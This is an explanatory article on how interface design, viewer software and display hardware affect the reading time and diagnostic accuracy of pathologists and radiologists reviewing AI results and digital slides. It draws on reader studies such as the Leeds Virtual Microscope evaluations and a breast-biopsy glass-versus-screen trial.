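# How interface design affects experts' speed and accuracy when they check AI outputs

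## What expert review is and how its speed and accuracy are measured

In expert review of AI outputs, a specialist examines what an AI system has found, counted or written and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. Much of the measured evidence comes from medicine, where the specialists are mostly radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, and pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue. They see the AI result in a viewer, the software they use to open, move through and judge images. The viewer's design affects how quickly they reach a suspicious spot, whether they see the AI's answer before forming their own, and how much effort it takes to disagree with it.

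To know what the interface contributes, researchers have to measure it separately from the AI, but most studies don't. A viewer can make a weak algorithm's mistakes easy to spot, and even a strong algorithm may come with marks that cover the tissue the pathologist needs to see.

### From the opened case to the recorded judgement

Radiologists open and read images, such as chest radiographs, in the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes how this software collects the finished images and builds a worklist for each radiologist according to department policy and specialty. When the radiologist opens a case, PACS lays out the images by a hanging protocol, a set of rules for which image appears where. If the layout does not suit the case, the radiologist rearranges it by hand, which often takes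 considerable time, according to *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal imaging*.

The radiologist then reads the film, enlarging part of it, changing the contrast, perhaps measuring a shadow, and comparing it with last year's radiograph to see whether the shadow has grown. Software can do some of this measuring and comparing. In *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression*, researchers counted mouse clicks as well as seconds. One reader's median fell from 144 clicks to 38 with an AI tool that measured and tracked tumours across scans.

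The AI result may appear beside the film or in a separate program. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes a system that shows the AI output for whichever patient the radiologist has open in PACS, so the radiologist doesn't have to change workstations or start other software. A heatmap, which is a coloured overlay on the regions that the AI found suspicious, can obscure the anatomy beneath it. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists asked for heatmaps that they could switch on and off, and one wanted the AI image at the same size as the original film. The last step is the report, where an AI draft means that the radiologist types less but has to proofread more.

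Examining a tissue slide takes more navigation. A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole slide image, often with several billion pixels. At full magnification, an image of four billion pixels would fill nearly 500 4K screens, so the pathologist starts from an overview, picks a region, zooms in, moves the view sideways and zooms out again. *An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy* (Roa-Peña, Gómez and Romero, 2010) recorded four pathologists doing this on six slides. According to the summary in *The pathologist is not a lonely sailor on the sea* (Mello-Thoms, 2011), they spent about half of their time on close examination and the other half moving, zooming and changing the view. The sample is small, so the percentage is uncertain, but a faster viewer could save time even if navigation took a much smaller share.

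The pathologist may also compare the slide with a neighbouring slice of the same tissue under an immunostain, which makes a chosen protein visible. A viewer that moves both images together saves the pathologist from having to find the same spot twice. If an AI system has counted the stained cells, the pathologist still has to check that it counted in the right area. For the recording step, Wu and Tsang (2023), in *Cognition and human-computer interaction in pathology*, advise laying out the screen in the order the pathologist works, with stain results first, then the diagnosis, then flags for pending tests, then billing codes. They also suggest counting the clicks needed to order a stain, but they don't measure how much time any of this advice saves.

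### Speed, concordance and fine detail

Researchers usually measure speed as reading time, the time from opening a case to recording a judgement. Studies start and stop timing at different points, and some include loading images or writing the report, so their times are hard to compare.

Viewer logs give more detail about how experts review an image. *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images* used logs from a web viewer that recorded the position, magnification and time of every view while 32 pathologists made 1,073 interpretations. *Expertise in clinical pathology* uses such logs to count sideways movements and switches between zooming in and zooming out, and to measure the time until the view first centres on an area crucial for the diagnosis. Researchers can use these measures to distinguish an interface that shortens the search from one that only hurries the decision.

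Concordance is agreement between two judgements of the same case, whether by one reader on two occasions, by different readers, or by a reader and a reference diagnosis. The reference may come from a panel of experts, a biopsy or a single senior colleague. High concordance between readers is weaker evidence of accuracy when they have all seen the same AI mark (a box, outline, heatmap or symbol that shows where the AI found something), because they may all have made the same error by following it.

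Fine-detail judgement concerns findings that depend on very small features. Pathologists count dividing cells to grade some tumours, search lymph nodes for metastases about a millimetre across, and decide whether a borderline lesion is benign or malignant. Studies should report results for such cases separately. If 5 slides in 100 contain a tiny metastasis and a poor viewer makes the reader miss two of them, overall concordance drops by only two percentage points, but the reader has missed 40% of the cases that needed the most care.

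### How reader studies work

A reader study is an experiment in which several experts, called readers, interpret the same set of cases under different conditions. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* distinguishes reader studies from surveys of whether clinicians like a feature, since liking a feature may have little to do with diagnostic performance.

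Readers differ in skill and cases differ in difficulty, so a result may depend on which readers and images a study happened to include. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, therefore presents an analysis that treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. The sample of readers is usually small. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 studies, found a median of six readers per study.

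In a crossover design, each reader works under every condition. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* used this design for heart scans. The researchers split six readers into two groups and 119 cases into two sets. One group read the first set with AI colour maps and the second without, and the other group did the reverse. After at least two weeks the groups swapped conditions, so every reader read each case both with and without the maps, for a total of 1,428 readings (6 × 119 × 2). The design compares each reader's own results across conditions, so a naturally fast reader does not favour either one.

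Its weakness is that someone who recognises a case will judge it faster the second time. Researchers therefore leave a gap between the two sessions, called the washout. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises makers of AI that marks suspicious areas on scans, recommends at least four weeks. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found gaps from one week to six months. It also found four studies with no gap, in which readers saw the AI result straight after giving their own answer and could change it.

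Those four used second reading, in which the expert judges first, then sees the AI result and may revise. In concurrent reading, the AI result is visible from the start. When a single session yields both the unaided and the aided answer, the aided time includes the unaided time, so the study cannot detect any time saved by using the AI.

Most reader studies take place in a laboratory, often with a higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see and without the patient's history. The FDA warns that enriching the case set with diseased cases will probably change how readers perform. Differences between two conditions are more likely to hold in the clinic than the absolute scores are.

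### One hundred invented cases

Suppose one reader judges 100 cases twice, once alone and once with AI. Twenty patients have the disease and 80 do not. An AI result is a false negative if the AI labels a diseased case normal or fails to mark a lesion, and a false positive if it labels a healthy case abnormal or marks harmless tissue.

**Invented figures, for illustration only**

| Type of case | Cases | Reader correct alone | Reader correct with AI |
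|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, AI correct | 17 | 12 | 16 |
| Diseased, AI false-negative | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy, AI correct | 73 | 59 | 70 |
| Healthy, AI false-positive | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 89 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased. The reader finds 12 + 2 = 14 of 20 (70%) alone and 17 of 20 (85%) with AI. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. It rises from 64 of 80 (80%) alone to 72 of 80 (90%) with AI.

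A reader can raise sensitivity by flagging more cases, but doing so lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a reader tells diseased cases from healthy ones, regardless of how readily the reader flags cases. Readers rate their suspicion on a scale, and the analyst plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for every cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

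The 100 cases contain 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. With only yes or no as ratings, the unaided reader puts 14 × 64 = 896 pairs in the right order and ties on 608. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (896 + 304) / 1,600 = 0.75. With AI, the AUC is 0.875. Real studies use finer scales, of up to 100 points, which leave fewer ties. The FDA wants sensitivity and specificity to come from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and not from a cut-off that the analyst applies to the ratings afterwards.

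Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The unaided reader agrees with the reference diagnosis on 78% of cases. The reader calls 30 cases diseased and 70 healthy, while the reference has 20 and 80, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.62. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.78 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.42. With AI, the reader calls 25 cases diseased, chance agreement is 0.65, and kappa rises to 0.69. Correcting for chance matters most when disease is rare. Someone who called all 100 patients healthy would agree with the reference on 80 of them but have a kappa of zero.

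### What the average hides

The reader did better with AI on every one of these measures, but the 11 extra correct answers are a net figure. With AI, the reader's score rose from 71 to 86 on the 90 cases where the AI was right and fell from 7 to 3 on the 10 where it was wrong.

The average gain also depends on how often the AI errs. In this invented example, the AI's help raises accuracy by about 17 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 40 when the AI is wrong. The gain therefore disappears once the AI is wrong on about 29% of cases. A hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in the study could be closer to that point than the published average suggests.

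Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated result they would have judged wrong if working alone. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Measuring it requires each reader's unaided judgement of the same cases, and enough wrong AI results to distinguish the bias from the normal variation when someone reads a case twice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) built their case set for this purpose in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, and half of the scans had at least one false-positive finding.

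Readers can also err by rejecting correct AI answers. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the rejection of an algorithm's information "algorithmic aversion". This could explain some of the four cases in the table where the AI was right and the reader was still wrong after seeing its answer.

Published results do not always allow this breakdown. Of the 45 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), 13 analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. The average is easier to judge when a paper also reports how individual answers changed. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number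 of assessments with correct follow-up advice on lung nodules rose from 94 to 100 out of 140 with AI. Seven wrong answers became correct and one correct answer became wrong.

### Testing an AI and testing its interface

A study that compares reading with and without AI tests the algorithm and its interface together. Readers in the AI condition receive the algorithm's findings, marked in a particular way and shown at a particular moment. If they improve, a hospital learns that this combination helped under the study's conditions, but the result gives a designer little evidence about which part to keep. Testing the interface requires changing it while keeping the AI results the same. In the experiment by Ewals and colleagues, for example, half of the radiologists saw the AI's findings alone and the other half also saw a list of each nodule's characteristics.

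Few studies compare two displays, and regulation is probably part of the reason. The FDA guidance lists the timing of the AI result and the size, shape and number of its marks among the things that may affect clinical performance. But it generally recommends reading without the device as the control, so a company that wants to sell its product has a strong reason to compare AI with no AI and much less reason to compare two displays.

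The research literature has the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counted 87 studies that compared people alone with people plus AI, 76 of which had positive outcomes. When Jackson and colleagues looked for studies of what makes AI help succeed or fail, they read 760 papers in full and discarded 209 that tested no factor that might affect the interaction. They dropped another 222 that had fewer than 30 participants, some of which may well have compared interfaces. Only two of the 45 studies they kept took place in real clinics. Later readers also can't always tell what the interface was like. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of work on lung nodules, found that papers barely described how radiologists used the AI or why they used it that way.

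Experiments on slide viewers that contain no AI partly fill the gap. Researchers at Leeds redesigned a viewer for speed, and others have compared digital slides with glass slides under a microscope. Because these experiments involve no algorithm, an algorithm's accuracy or a reader's trust in it can't be mistaken for an effect of the viewer. The experiments measure how much time and detail pathologists gain or lose through the way they see and move across the tissue. Pathologists who check AI marks on a whole slide image also have to see and move across the tissue.

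## The Leeds Virtual Microscope: redesigning a slide viewer for speed

When pathologists first tried to diagnose from whole slide images, they were much slower than with a microscope. In 2007, Darren Treanor and Philip Quirke of the University of Leeds presented a comparison that their group's later papers usually cite as a slowdown of about 60%. *Diagnosis of major cancer resection specimens with virtual slides* (Randell, Ruddle and colleagues, 2014) reports that the two pathologists in this comparison took 67% longer on average with digital slides across seven diagnostic tasks, and over 300% longer on some. Two pathologists is a very small sample, but Velez, Jukic and Ho also found a delay when they timed three pathologists on skin slides. Those three averaged 23 seconds per slide under the microscope and 34 or 38 seconds on screen, depending on the viewer.

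*The Design and Evaluation of Interfaces for Navigating Gigapixel Images* (Ruddle, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) gives an average time of two and a half minutes per glass slide, 57% of it spent viewing. If a 60% slowdown applied only to the viewing, each digital slide would take about 51 seconds longer, and a pathologist who reads 100 slides a day would need almost an hour and a half more. The Leeds group set out to build a desktop viewer, without AI, that was as fast as the microscope.

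### Why the early viewers were slow

Through a microscope, a pathologist sees a circle of tissue that would fill about 7.2 million pixels of a whole slide image. A full-HD screen has 2.07 million pixels, so at the same magnification it shows 29% of the microscope's field. The pathologist therefore needs three to four times as many views to cover the same tissue on screen, and sees less of the surrounding tissue that would help them decide where to move next.

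To see tissue outside the view, a pathologist has to pan, or move the image sideways. In most viewers this meant holding down the mouse button and dragging. Each drag moved the image by at most one screen width, and then the pathologist had to move the mouse back and start again. Pathologists in the first Leeds evaluation panned an average of 152,000 image pixels per slide, which would take about 80 full-width drags on a full-HD screen.

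They could also zoom out, find the next place and zoom in again, but moving between many distant places this way takes a long series of zooms and pans, which Ruddle and colleagues call screen thrashing. Microscope users mostly avoid it, since changing the lens and refocusing takes them about three seconds. Slow loading made the early viewers even more tiresome. *Virtual reality microscope versus conventional microscope regarding time to diagnosis* (Randell, Ruddle and colleagues, 2013) mentions complaints about blurred blocks of pixels that stayed on screen until the sharp image arrived. *Integration and acceleration of virtual microscopy as the key to successful implementation* also lists slow image transfer as an obstacle to routine use, and calls the ordinary computer mouse inadequate.

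Viewers had a small overview of the whole slide that pathologists could click to jump to another area. In most viewers, the overview was about as big as a real glass slide, so small suspicious regions did not show up on it and pathologists could not point at them accurately.

### The scale difference

The scale difference measures how coarse an overview is. It is the scale of the detail view, where the pathologist examines the tissue, divided by the scale of the overview.

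The gastrointestinal biopsy slides in the first Leeds evaluation averaged 143,520 pixels wide. An overview 1,440 pixels wide shrinks such a slide by a factor of 143,520 / 1,440 = 99.7, while the detail view at full resolution shows each image pixel as one screen pixel. The scale difference between the two views is therefore about 100, so moving the cursor one pixel in the overview moves the detail view by about 100 image pixels. At the scanner's resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, that is 25 micrometres of tissue, the width of a cell or two. If the pathologist zooms out to a quarter of the magnification, the scale difference falls to 25.

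Design guidelines recommend a scale difference of at most 20 or 30 between views, and an extra view at an intermediate scale if the difference is larger. Ruddle and colleagues calculated the scale difference for map websites and pathology viewers on a full-HD screen, and for their own viewer on its larger display.

| Interface | Scale difference |
|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 16 |
| Google Maps | 33 |
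| Leeds viewer, skin slides | 32 |
| Leeds viewer, gastrointestinal biopsies | 100 |
| Aperio ImageScope (pathology) | 280 |
| Omnyx and Philips viewers (pathology) | 1,174 |

At a scale difference of 1,174, one overview pixel covers 0.29 mm of tissue. A full-HD detail view at full resolution is only 0.27 mm high, so the smallest possible vertical movement in the overview shifts the detail view by more than its own height. The pathologist gets near the target and then has to drag the image the rest of the way.

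On the larger Leeds display, the detail view of an average gastrointestinal biopsy covers a box of about 43 × 26 pixels in the overview, so the pathologist can bring a target on screen by pointing anywhere within a box of that size around it. Ruddle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people took twice as long to select a one-pixel target as a nine-pixel target, and made four times as many errors.

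### A large overview and panning without clicking

The group had already built a very large viewer from 28 computer screens, which Treanor, Jordan-Owers and colleagues (2009) used in *Virtual reality Powerwall versus conventional microscope for viewing pathology slides*. It was 3 metres wide, had 54 million pixels, and let pathologists diagnose about as fast as with a microscope, according to the group's later papers. It was too big for a pathologist's office, so the researchers spent six months developing a desktop version and tested variants with nine pathologists.

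The Leeds Virtual Microscope used three 27-inch monitors, placed side by side in portrait position, with a total of 11 million pixels. This gave pathologists a larger field of view than a conventional microscope, and they could see a whole slide at low magnification as soon as it opened. An overview of the slide filled the 1,440-pixel width of the right-hand monitor at the top and usually contained more than a million pixels.

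The researchers tried four ways of panning:

- Steering, as in a driving game: the further the cursor was from the centre, the faster the image moved. Pathologists could follow a strip of tissue easily, but precise movements were slow.
- Clicking on a spot to bring it to the centre. This suited close inspection of a small area, but reaching another part of the slide took large mouse movements.
- Dragging in either the detail view or the overview. On such a wide display the cursor had to travel a long way between the two, so pathologists stayed in the detail view and the screen thrashing returned.
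- Locking the cursor inside the overview, so that any movement of the mouse panned the image and no click was necessary.

They chose the locked cursor. Some pathologists disliked it at first, probably because they were used to Google Maps, but became comfortable with it after an explanation and some practice. The software averaged slow cursor movements over five frames to keep the image from jerking.

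The researchers made each zoom step double or halve the magnification, as on a microscope, using either the scroll wheel or the keyboard. They dropped a version that zoomed by double-clicking. Pathologists also rejected zooming towards the cursor, as in Google Maps, in favour of zooming towards the centre of the view. They wanted a quarter-second animation between steps because an instant change was less comfortable. The researchers had ruled out a magnifying-glass display from the start because it distorts the image around the enlarged part. The distortion makes it harder to find a place again, and pathologists often go back to compare features.

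### Sixteen pathologists, twelve cases each

Eight consultants and eight trainees took part in the first evaluation. Each diagnosed six single-slide cases with the microscope and six with the viewer, half of them gastrointestinal biopsies and half skin specimens. The researchers varied the order and swapped the sets of slides between the two instruments, so neither instrument got the easier cases. No reader saw a case twice, so no washout period was needed. The readers' experience still favoured the microscope. The consultants had a median of 17.5 years' experience in pathology, whereas the median reader had seen about 35 digital slides and had at most half an hour of individual training on the viewer.

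Some slides take much longer to read than others, so Randell and colleagues divided each reading time by the consultants' average time for that slide. A value of 1.06 means the reading took 6% longer than that average.

| Readers and slides | Microscope | Leeds viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants, gastrointestinal | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Consultants, skin | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Trainees, gastrointestinal | 1.52 | 1.43 |
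| Trainees, skin | 1.33 | 1.39 |

Consultants took 20% longer with the viewer on gastrointestinal slides and 24% longer on skin. Trainees were slightly faster on gastrointestinal slides and slightly slower on skin. Ruddle and colleagues analysed the same experiment and reported an overall slowdown of 18%, which was not statistically significant. The four rows in the table average only 8%, perhaps because dividing by each slide's usual time keeps the slowest slides from dominating the result.

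These times leave out eight of the 192 readings. In six of them, the reader wrote "don't know". In the other two, trainees using the digital viewer misread the same slide of a benign mole, an error that could have harmed the patient. Readers also made six minor errors with the viewer, but they made no errors with the microscope. The researchers had not designed the study to measure accuracy, but they called the pattern concerning.

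One of them went back to the slides with errors and found that he needed at least twice the magnification on screen to see the relevant features with confidence. At low magnification, the mole's cells looked pale and finely textured under the microscope but dark and coarse on the monitor, which made them look more suspicious. Scanning, image compression, the office-grade monitors or the readers' inexperience may have been responsible.

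The consultants also worked at higher magnification with the viewer. On gastrointestinal slides, they averaged about 149×, compared with 80× on the microscope, and changed magnification nearly 15 times per slide instead of five. The interface probably caused some of this, because it did not display the current magnification. They often zoomed too far and immediately had to correct it.

The software recorded every movement, so Ruddle and colleagues could check whether pathologists used the viewer as intended. Pathologists spent 49% of their time panning or zooming, close to the half that Roa-Peña and colleagues had found. When they moved quickly and directly to another place, they covered 95% of the distance without first zooming out to find it. Zooming out to move around, a habit from the microscope, was therefore less common than the early video review had suggested.

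The guideline on scale difference was too cautious for this task. Readers did 60% of their search panning at scale differences above 30. The researchers checked videos of the ten readings with the largest number of tiny cursor movements and found apparent difficulty in about 6% of those movements.

### Why "not significant" does not mean equally fast

When a difference is not statistically significant, chance could easily produce one that large even if the two instruments were equally fast. The same data may fit a substantial slowdown just as well. A confidence interval shows this better because it gives the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results.

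The 2013 paper reports enough to make a rough estimate of the interval. The average reading time across the table's rows is 1.16 for the microscope and 1.25 for the viewer, a difference of 0.09. The F statistic, which compares this difference with the variation between readers, was 0.87. Its square root, 0.93, is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.10. With 16 readers in two groups, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.14 standard errors on either side of the difference, from −0.12 to 0.31. Relative to the microscope time, the interval runs from 10% faster to 26% slower with the viewer.

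A claim of equal speed needs an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance what difference they could tolerate, say 10%, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the true difference were zero and readers varied as much as these did, the study would have needed about 50 readers for an interval that narrow. The Leeds researchers wrote that demonstrating equivalence would take a much larger study.

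### Cases with many slides

In the Leeds cancer centre, half of all slides belong to cases with at least 11 slides. The second version of the viewer laid out the whole case as one continuous surface, so pathologists could pan from slide to slide. One medical-grade monitor with 6.7 million pixels showed the detail. It replaced the first version's three monitors because pathologists had wasted time moving tissue out from behind the monitor frames. A second monitor showed an overview of the current slide and a life-size overview of all slides in the case.

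An early design had separate modes for surveying the case and inspecting a slide, but pathologists found that switching modes slowed them down. The researchers therefore kept both overviews on screen all the time. The case overview had a scale difference of 852 at full resolution, far too large for precise movement under the old scheme. They adjusted the panning speed to the magnification, so that the same hand movement shifted the image less when the pathologist had zoomed in. A click still took the pathologist straight to any place on any slide.

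Twelve consultants each read two cancer cases from their own specialty, one with the viewer and one with the microscope. The cases had 12 to 25 slides. On average, the consultants were 2% slower with the viewer. The difference was again not significant, but Randell and colleagues warn that this does not establish equivalence. The consultants' diagnoses differed from the reference on five important features with the viewer and four with the microscope.

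The viewer almost eliminated the time spent changing slides, which at the microscope averaged 5.3 seconds per change and made up 16% of the total time. This should have made readers faster, but they used the time saved to look at slides again, making 6.6 times as many return visits as they did with the microscope.

The readers may have gone back to slides to check details that microscope users have to keep in memory, which could make the diagnosis more reliable. They may also have been exploring an unfamiliar tool, or filling the time they expected such a case to take. Trainees who have trouble summarising a case also tend to go back to slides. Twelve readers are too few to tell whether the extra viewing improved any diagnosis. Such a benefit wouldn't show up in reading time alone, because experts may check more when an interface makes checking easier, and so finish no sooner.

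### More pixels or a different way to move

The Leeds viewers changed both the screens and the panning, so a comparison with the microscope cannot separate their effects. *Effect of display resolution on time to diagnosis with virtual pathology slides* (Randell, Ambepitiya and colleagues, 2015) kept the software the same and changed the screens. Nine consultants searched lymph nodes for breast cancer metastases with a microscope, a single 2.3-megapixel monitor and the three-monitor, 11-megapixel display. The single monitor stood 44 cm from the edge of the desk and the larger display 80 cm, so they looked about equally wide. Any difference in results between the two displays would therefore come mainly from the number of pixels.

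The consultants were significantly faster with the microscope than with either display, and there was no significant difference between the displays. The researchers also measured how far into each reading the consultants first came across a cancer. This took significantly longer on the single monitor than with the microscope, while the larger display fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The researchers suggest that more pixels help pathologists spot a suspicious area in the initial overview, but the evidence for this is weak because the two displays did not differ significantly from each other.

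In this experiment, pathologists could pan in the overview or drag in the main view, and they made more than 80% of their mouse pans in the main view. The researchers think this explains why the three monitors did worse against the microscope than in the first evaluation, where the software had locked the cursor in the overview. That is plausible, but the task was also different. Pathologists searching for tiny metastases have to go through the whole slide, so they make fewer of the long jumps that a good overview shortens.

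Neither display prevented mistakes about fine detail. Two consultants, one on each display, missed the same metastases, the larger of which measured 0.31 × 0.10 mm. According to the logs, both had passed directly over them and zoomed in to high magnification, but they did not recognise the cells as cancer. On the glass slide, the metastases stood out much more clearly at low magnification.

If dragging is the problem, a different input device might solve it. *The Effect of User Interface on Diagnosis* (2023), a conference abstract, describes the SmartScope, a prototype that lets the pathologist move a mock glass slide by hand while the image follows on screen. Two dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin tissue, read 18 routine biopsies in three ways. They averaged 117 seconds with a mouse, 56 with the SmartScope and 24 with a microscope. The SmartScope's 61-second advantage over the mouse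 (95% confidence interval 38 to 84 seconds) closed about two thirds of the gap to the microscope. Agreement between the two readers was almost perfect with all three.

This study tests the interface more directly than a comparison of screen and glass would, because the readers used digital slides with both the mouse and the SmartScope. But it had only two readers, and the prototype's developers ran it. The mouse-based viewer was also unusually slow, with readers taking nearly five times as long as they did with the microscope. A new device has much more room to improve on such a viewer than on one that pathologists already find fast.

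The viewer company Corista had earlier developed a similar device, an artificial slide on a small laser-controlled platform. Its chief medical scientist, David Wilbur, describes the device in an interview with Turner (2019), in *Revamping the Digital Interface*. The Leeds wall of screens had inspired him, and he calls the mouse slow and laborious for reviewing slides, but he has a commercial interest in the device and gives no measurements. The Leeds researchers kept the mouse and changed what its movements did, and their readers came much closer to the microscope's speed than the SmartScope's readers did. The mouse itself is therefore a less likely cause of the slowness than having to drag an enormous image with it.

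### Stains side by side

The work described so far aimed to match the microscope. Clarke, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Faster than light (microscopy)*, tested the Leeds viewer on a task where the microscope has a disadvantage. Tumours in the liver have often spread from another organ. To find out which one, pathologists compare an ordinary stained slide with several immunostains, and at the microscope each comparison means changing slides.

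The new version showed the ordinary stain on the left half of a large monitor and an immunostain on the right. When the pathologist panned or zoomed in one half, the other followed. The space bar brought up the next immunostain while the ordinary stain stayed in place, and a smaller monitor displayed thumbnails of all the slides. This version had gone back to clicking and dragging for panning.

Eight consultants and eight senior trainees, none of them consultants in liver pathology, read three cases with the viewer and three others with the microscope. They averaged 4 minutes 3 seconds per case with the viewer and 5 minutes 24 seconds with the microscope. The 81-second difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 16 to 146 seconds). Readers made no serious errors with either instrument.

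Trainees saved 1 minute 54 seconds. Consultants saved 48 seconds, but this was not significant (p = 0.37), and the confidence interval ran from a saving of 2 minutes 41 seconds to a loss of 1 minute 5 seconds. The overall saving of 81 seconds lies well within that range. With only eight consultants, the study does not show that they benefit less than trainees, or that they benefit at all. The trainees may have done better because many had more experience with digital slides, or because they had seen liver specimens more recently.

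The benefit also varied between the two sets of cases. Readers saved almost two minutes per case on one set and a non-significant 44 seconds on the other, which contained a tumour of uncertain origin.

The contribution of the synchronised display is harder to determine. Timing at the microscope began when the reader picked up the first glass slide, so it included all slide handling. If slide changes took 16% of the time, as in the earlier study of cancer cases, they would account for about 52 of the 81 seconds. Any viewer that changes slides instantly could save those 52 seconds. A control group using a digital viewer without synchronised panels would have shown what the panels added. The researchers report that the two images were not always properly aligned, which caused trouble for less experienced users. Several of the researchers had benefited from the commercialisation of the Leeds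 viewer, and two held a related patent that they had assigned to a manufacturer.

Clarke and colleagues estimate that their hospital could save 67.5 hours of pathologists' time a year. Of its 60,000 cases a year, 5%, or 3,000, need extra stains, and saving 81 seconds on each gives 67.5 hours. That is less than two working weeks for one pathologist, spread over the whole department. Applying the confidence interval for the time saved per case gives a range of 13 to 122 hours.

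The number of cases is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the researchers say that about 13% of cases are large resections or have several immunostains, which would raise the estimate to 176 hours. But a liver biopsy with a full panel of stains offers more opportunities to save time than a case with one extra slide, so the average case may save less than 81 seconds.

### Reading times in routine work

Other experiments and hospital studies have found smaller gaps than the original 60%. Clarke and colleagues report that pathologists in a study by Hanna and colleagues were 19% slower on screen, but note that the monitors were small and the users relatively inexperienced. In *Diagnostic efficiency in digital pathology*, Mills, Gradecki and colleagues timed the reading of 510 cases. According to Clarke and colleagues, digital reading took four seconds longer on average, and by the end the slowest reader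 was nearly as fast on screen as with the microscope. Some of the delay measured in short experiments may therefore come from lack of practice rather than from the viewer.

*An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology* (2025) compares six months before a hospital switched to digital slides with six months after. The median time from opening to closing a case of surgically removed tissue fell 12.5%, from 304 seconds (5,425 cases) to 266 seconds (4,902 cases). The researchers name several tasks that became faster, including finding a spot on the overview, changing slides and retrieving a patient's earlier cases.

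These large numbers come from everyday work rather than a laboratory. But they are weaker evidence about the viewer than a crossover study, because each case was read only one way, and staff or case difficulty may have changed between the two periods. The hospital's record system measured how long each case was open, including any time spent on the report.

*Non-diagnostic time in digital pathology* reports a 40% gain in productivity over microscopy, based on ten years of data. This figure combines faster diagnosis with savings elsewhere, such as a single login for several tasks, so it does not measure how much of the gain came from how pathologists move through a slide.

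## Glass slides against digital slides: agreement and fine detail

A pathologist may read a digital slide as quickly as a glass one but reach a different diagnosis. To measure how often this happens, researchers have pathologists read the same tissue under a microscope and on a screen. When the diagnoses differ, the cause may be the scanner or monitor rather than the viewing software. These studies don't involve AI, but AI marks appear only on digital slides, so any detail lost in scanning is also missing when a pathologist checks an AI result.

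Two large studies seem to contradict each other. In an American study of breast biopsies, borderline diagnoses were less reliable on screen than on glass, while a British study of four kinds of tissue found almost no difference.

### Breast biopsies in the United States

In *A randomized study comparing digital imaging to traditional glass slide microscopy for breast biopsy and cancer diagnosis*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned pathologists to glass or digital slides. Mercan, Shapiro and colleagues (2017) describe the cases and readers in a companion paper, *Characterizing Diagnostic Search Patterns in Digital Breast Pathology*. The researchers took 240 biopsies from registries in Vermont and New Hampshire, cut a new slide from each, and divided the cases into four sets of 60. They invited more than 200 pathologists from eight states who regularly read breast biopsies.

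Each pathologist read one set of cases twice, and some switched between glass and digital slides for the second reading. The researchers reordered the cases for that reading and did not tell the pathologists that they had seen them before.

Three experienced breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses by judging each case separately, then agreeing on an answer in webinars and meetings. They called 60 biopsies benign and 22 invasive cancer. Another 78 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts. The remaining 80 had atypia, cells that look abnormal but are not cancer.

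Elmore and colleagues estimated how often such a panel would confirm a diagnosis made in ordinary practice, where atypia is much rarer than in the test sets. The first two columns of figures below give their estimates. For each panel diagnosis, the last column gives the share of readings that matched it, calculated from the counts that Mercan and colleagues report for 87 pathologists reading on screen.

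| Diagnosis | Panel confirms reader, glass | Panel confirms reader, screen | Reader matches panel, screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| DCIS | 70% | 57% | 81% |
| Atypia | 38% | 28% | 50% |

Atypia is the least reliable diagnosis on both glass and digital slides. The panel would reject 62 of every 100 atypia diagnoses made on glass and 72 of every 100 made on screen, so most of the disagreement occurs even with glass slides. For DCIS, the number of rejected diagnoses per 100 rises from 30 on glass to 43 on screen.

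Readers are wrong most often on borderline categories, partly because they can err in either direction. When the panel had diagnosed atypia, 28% of the screen readings were milder than the panel's diagnosis and 22% were more severe. Invasive cancer is the most severe category, so readers can't overstate it, and its spread into the surrounding tissue is usually easier to see. Telling atypia from DCIS depends on how individual cells look and how much of a duct they fill, so a slight loss of sharpness may change the diagnosis.

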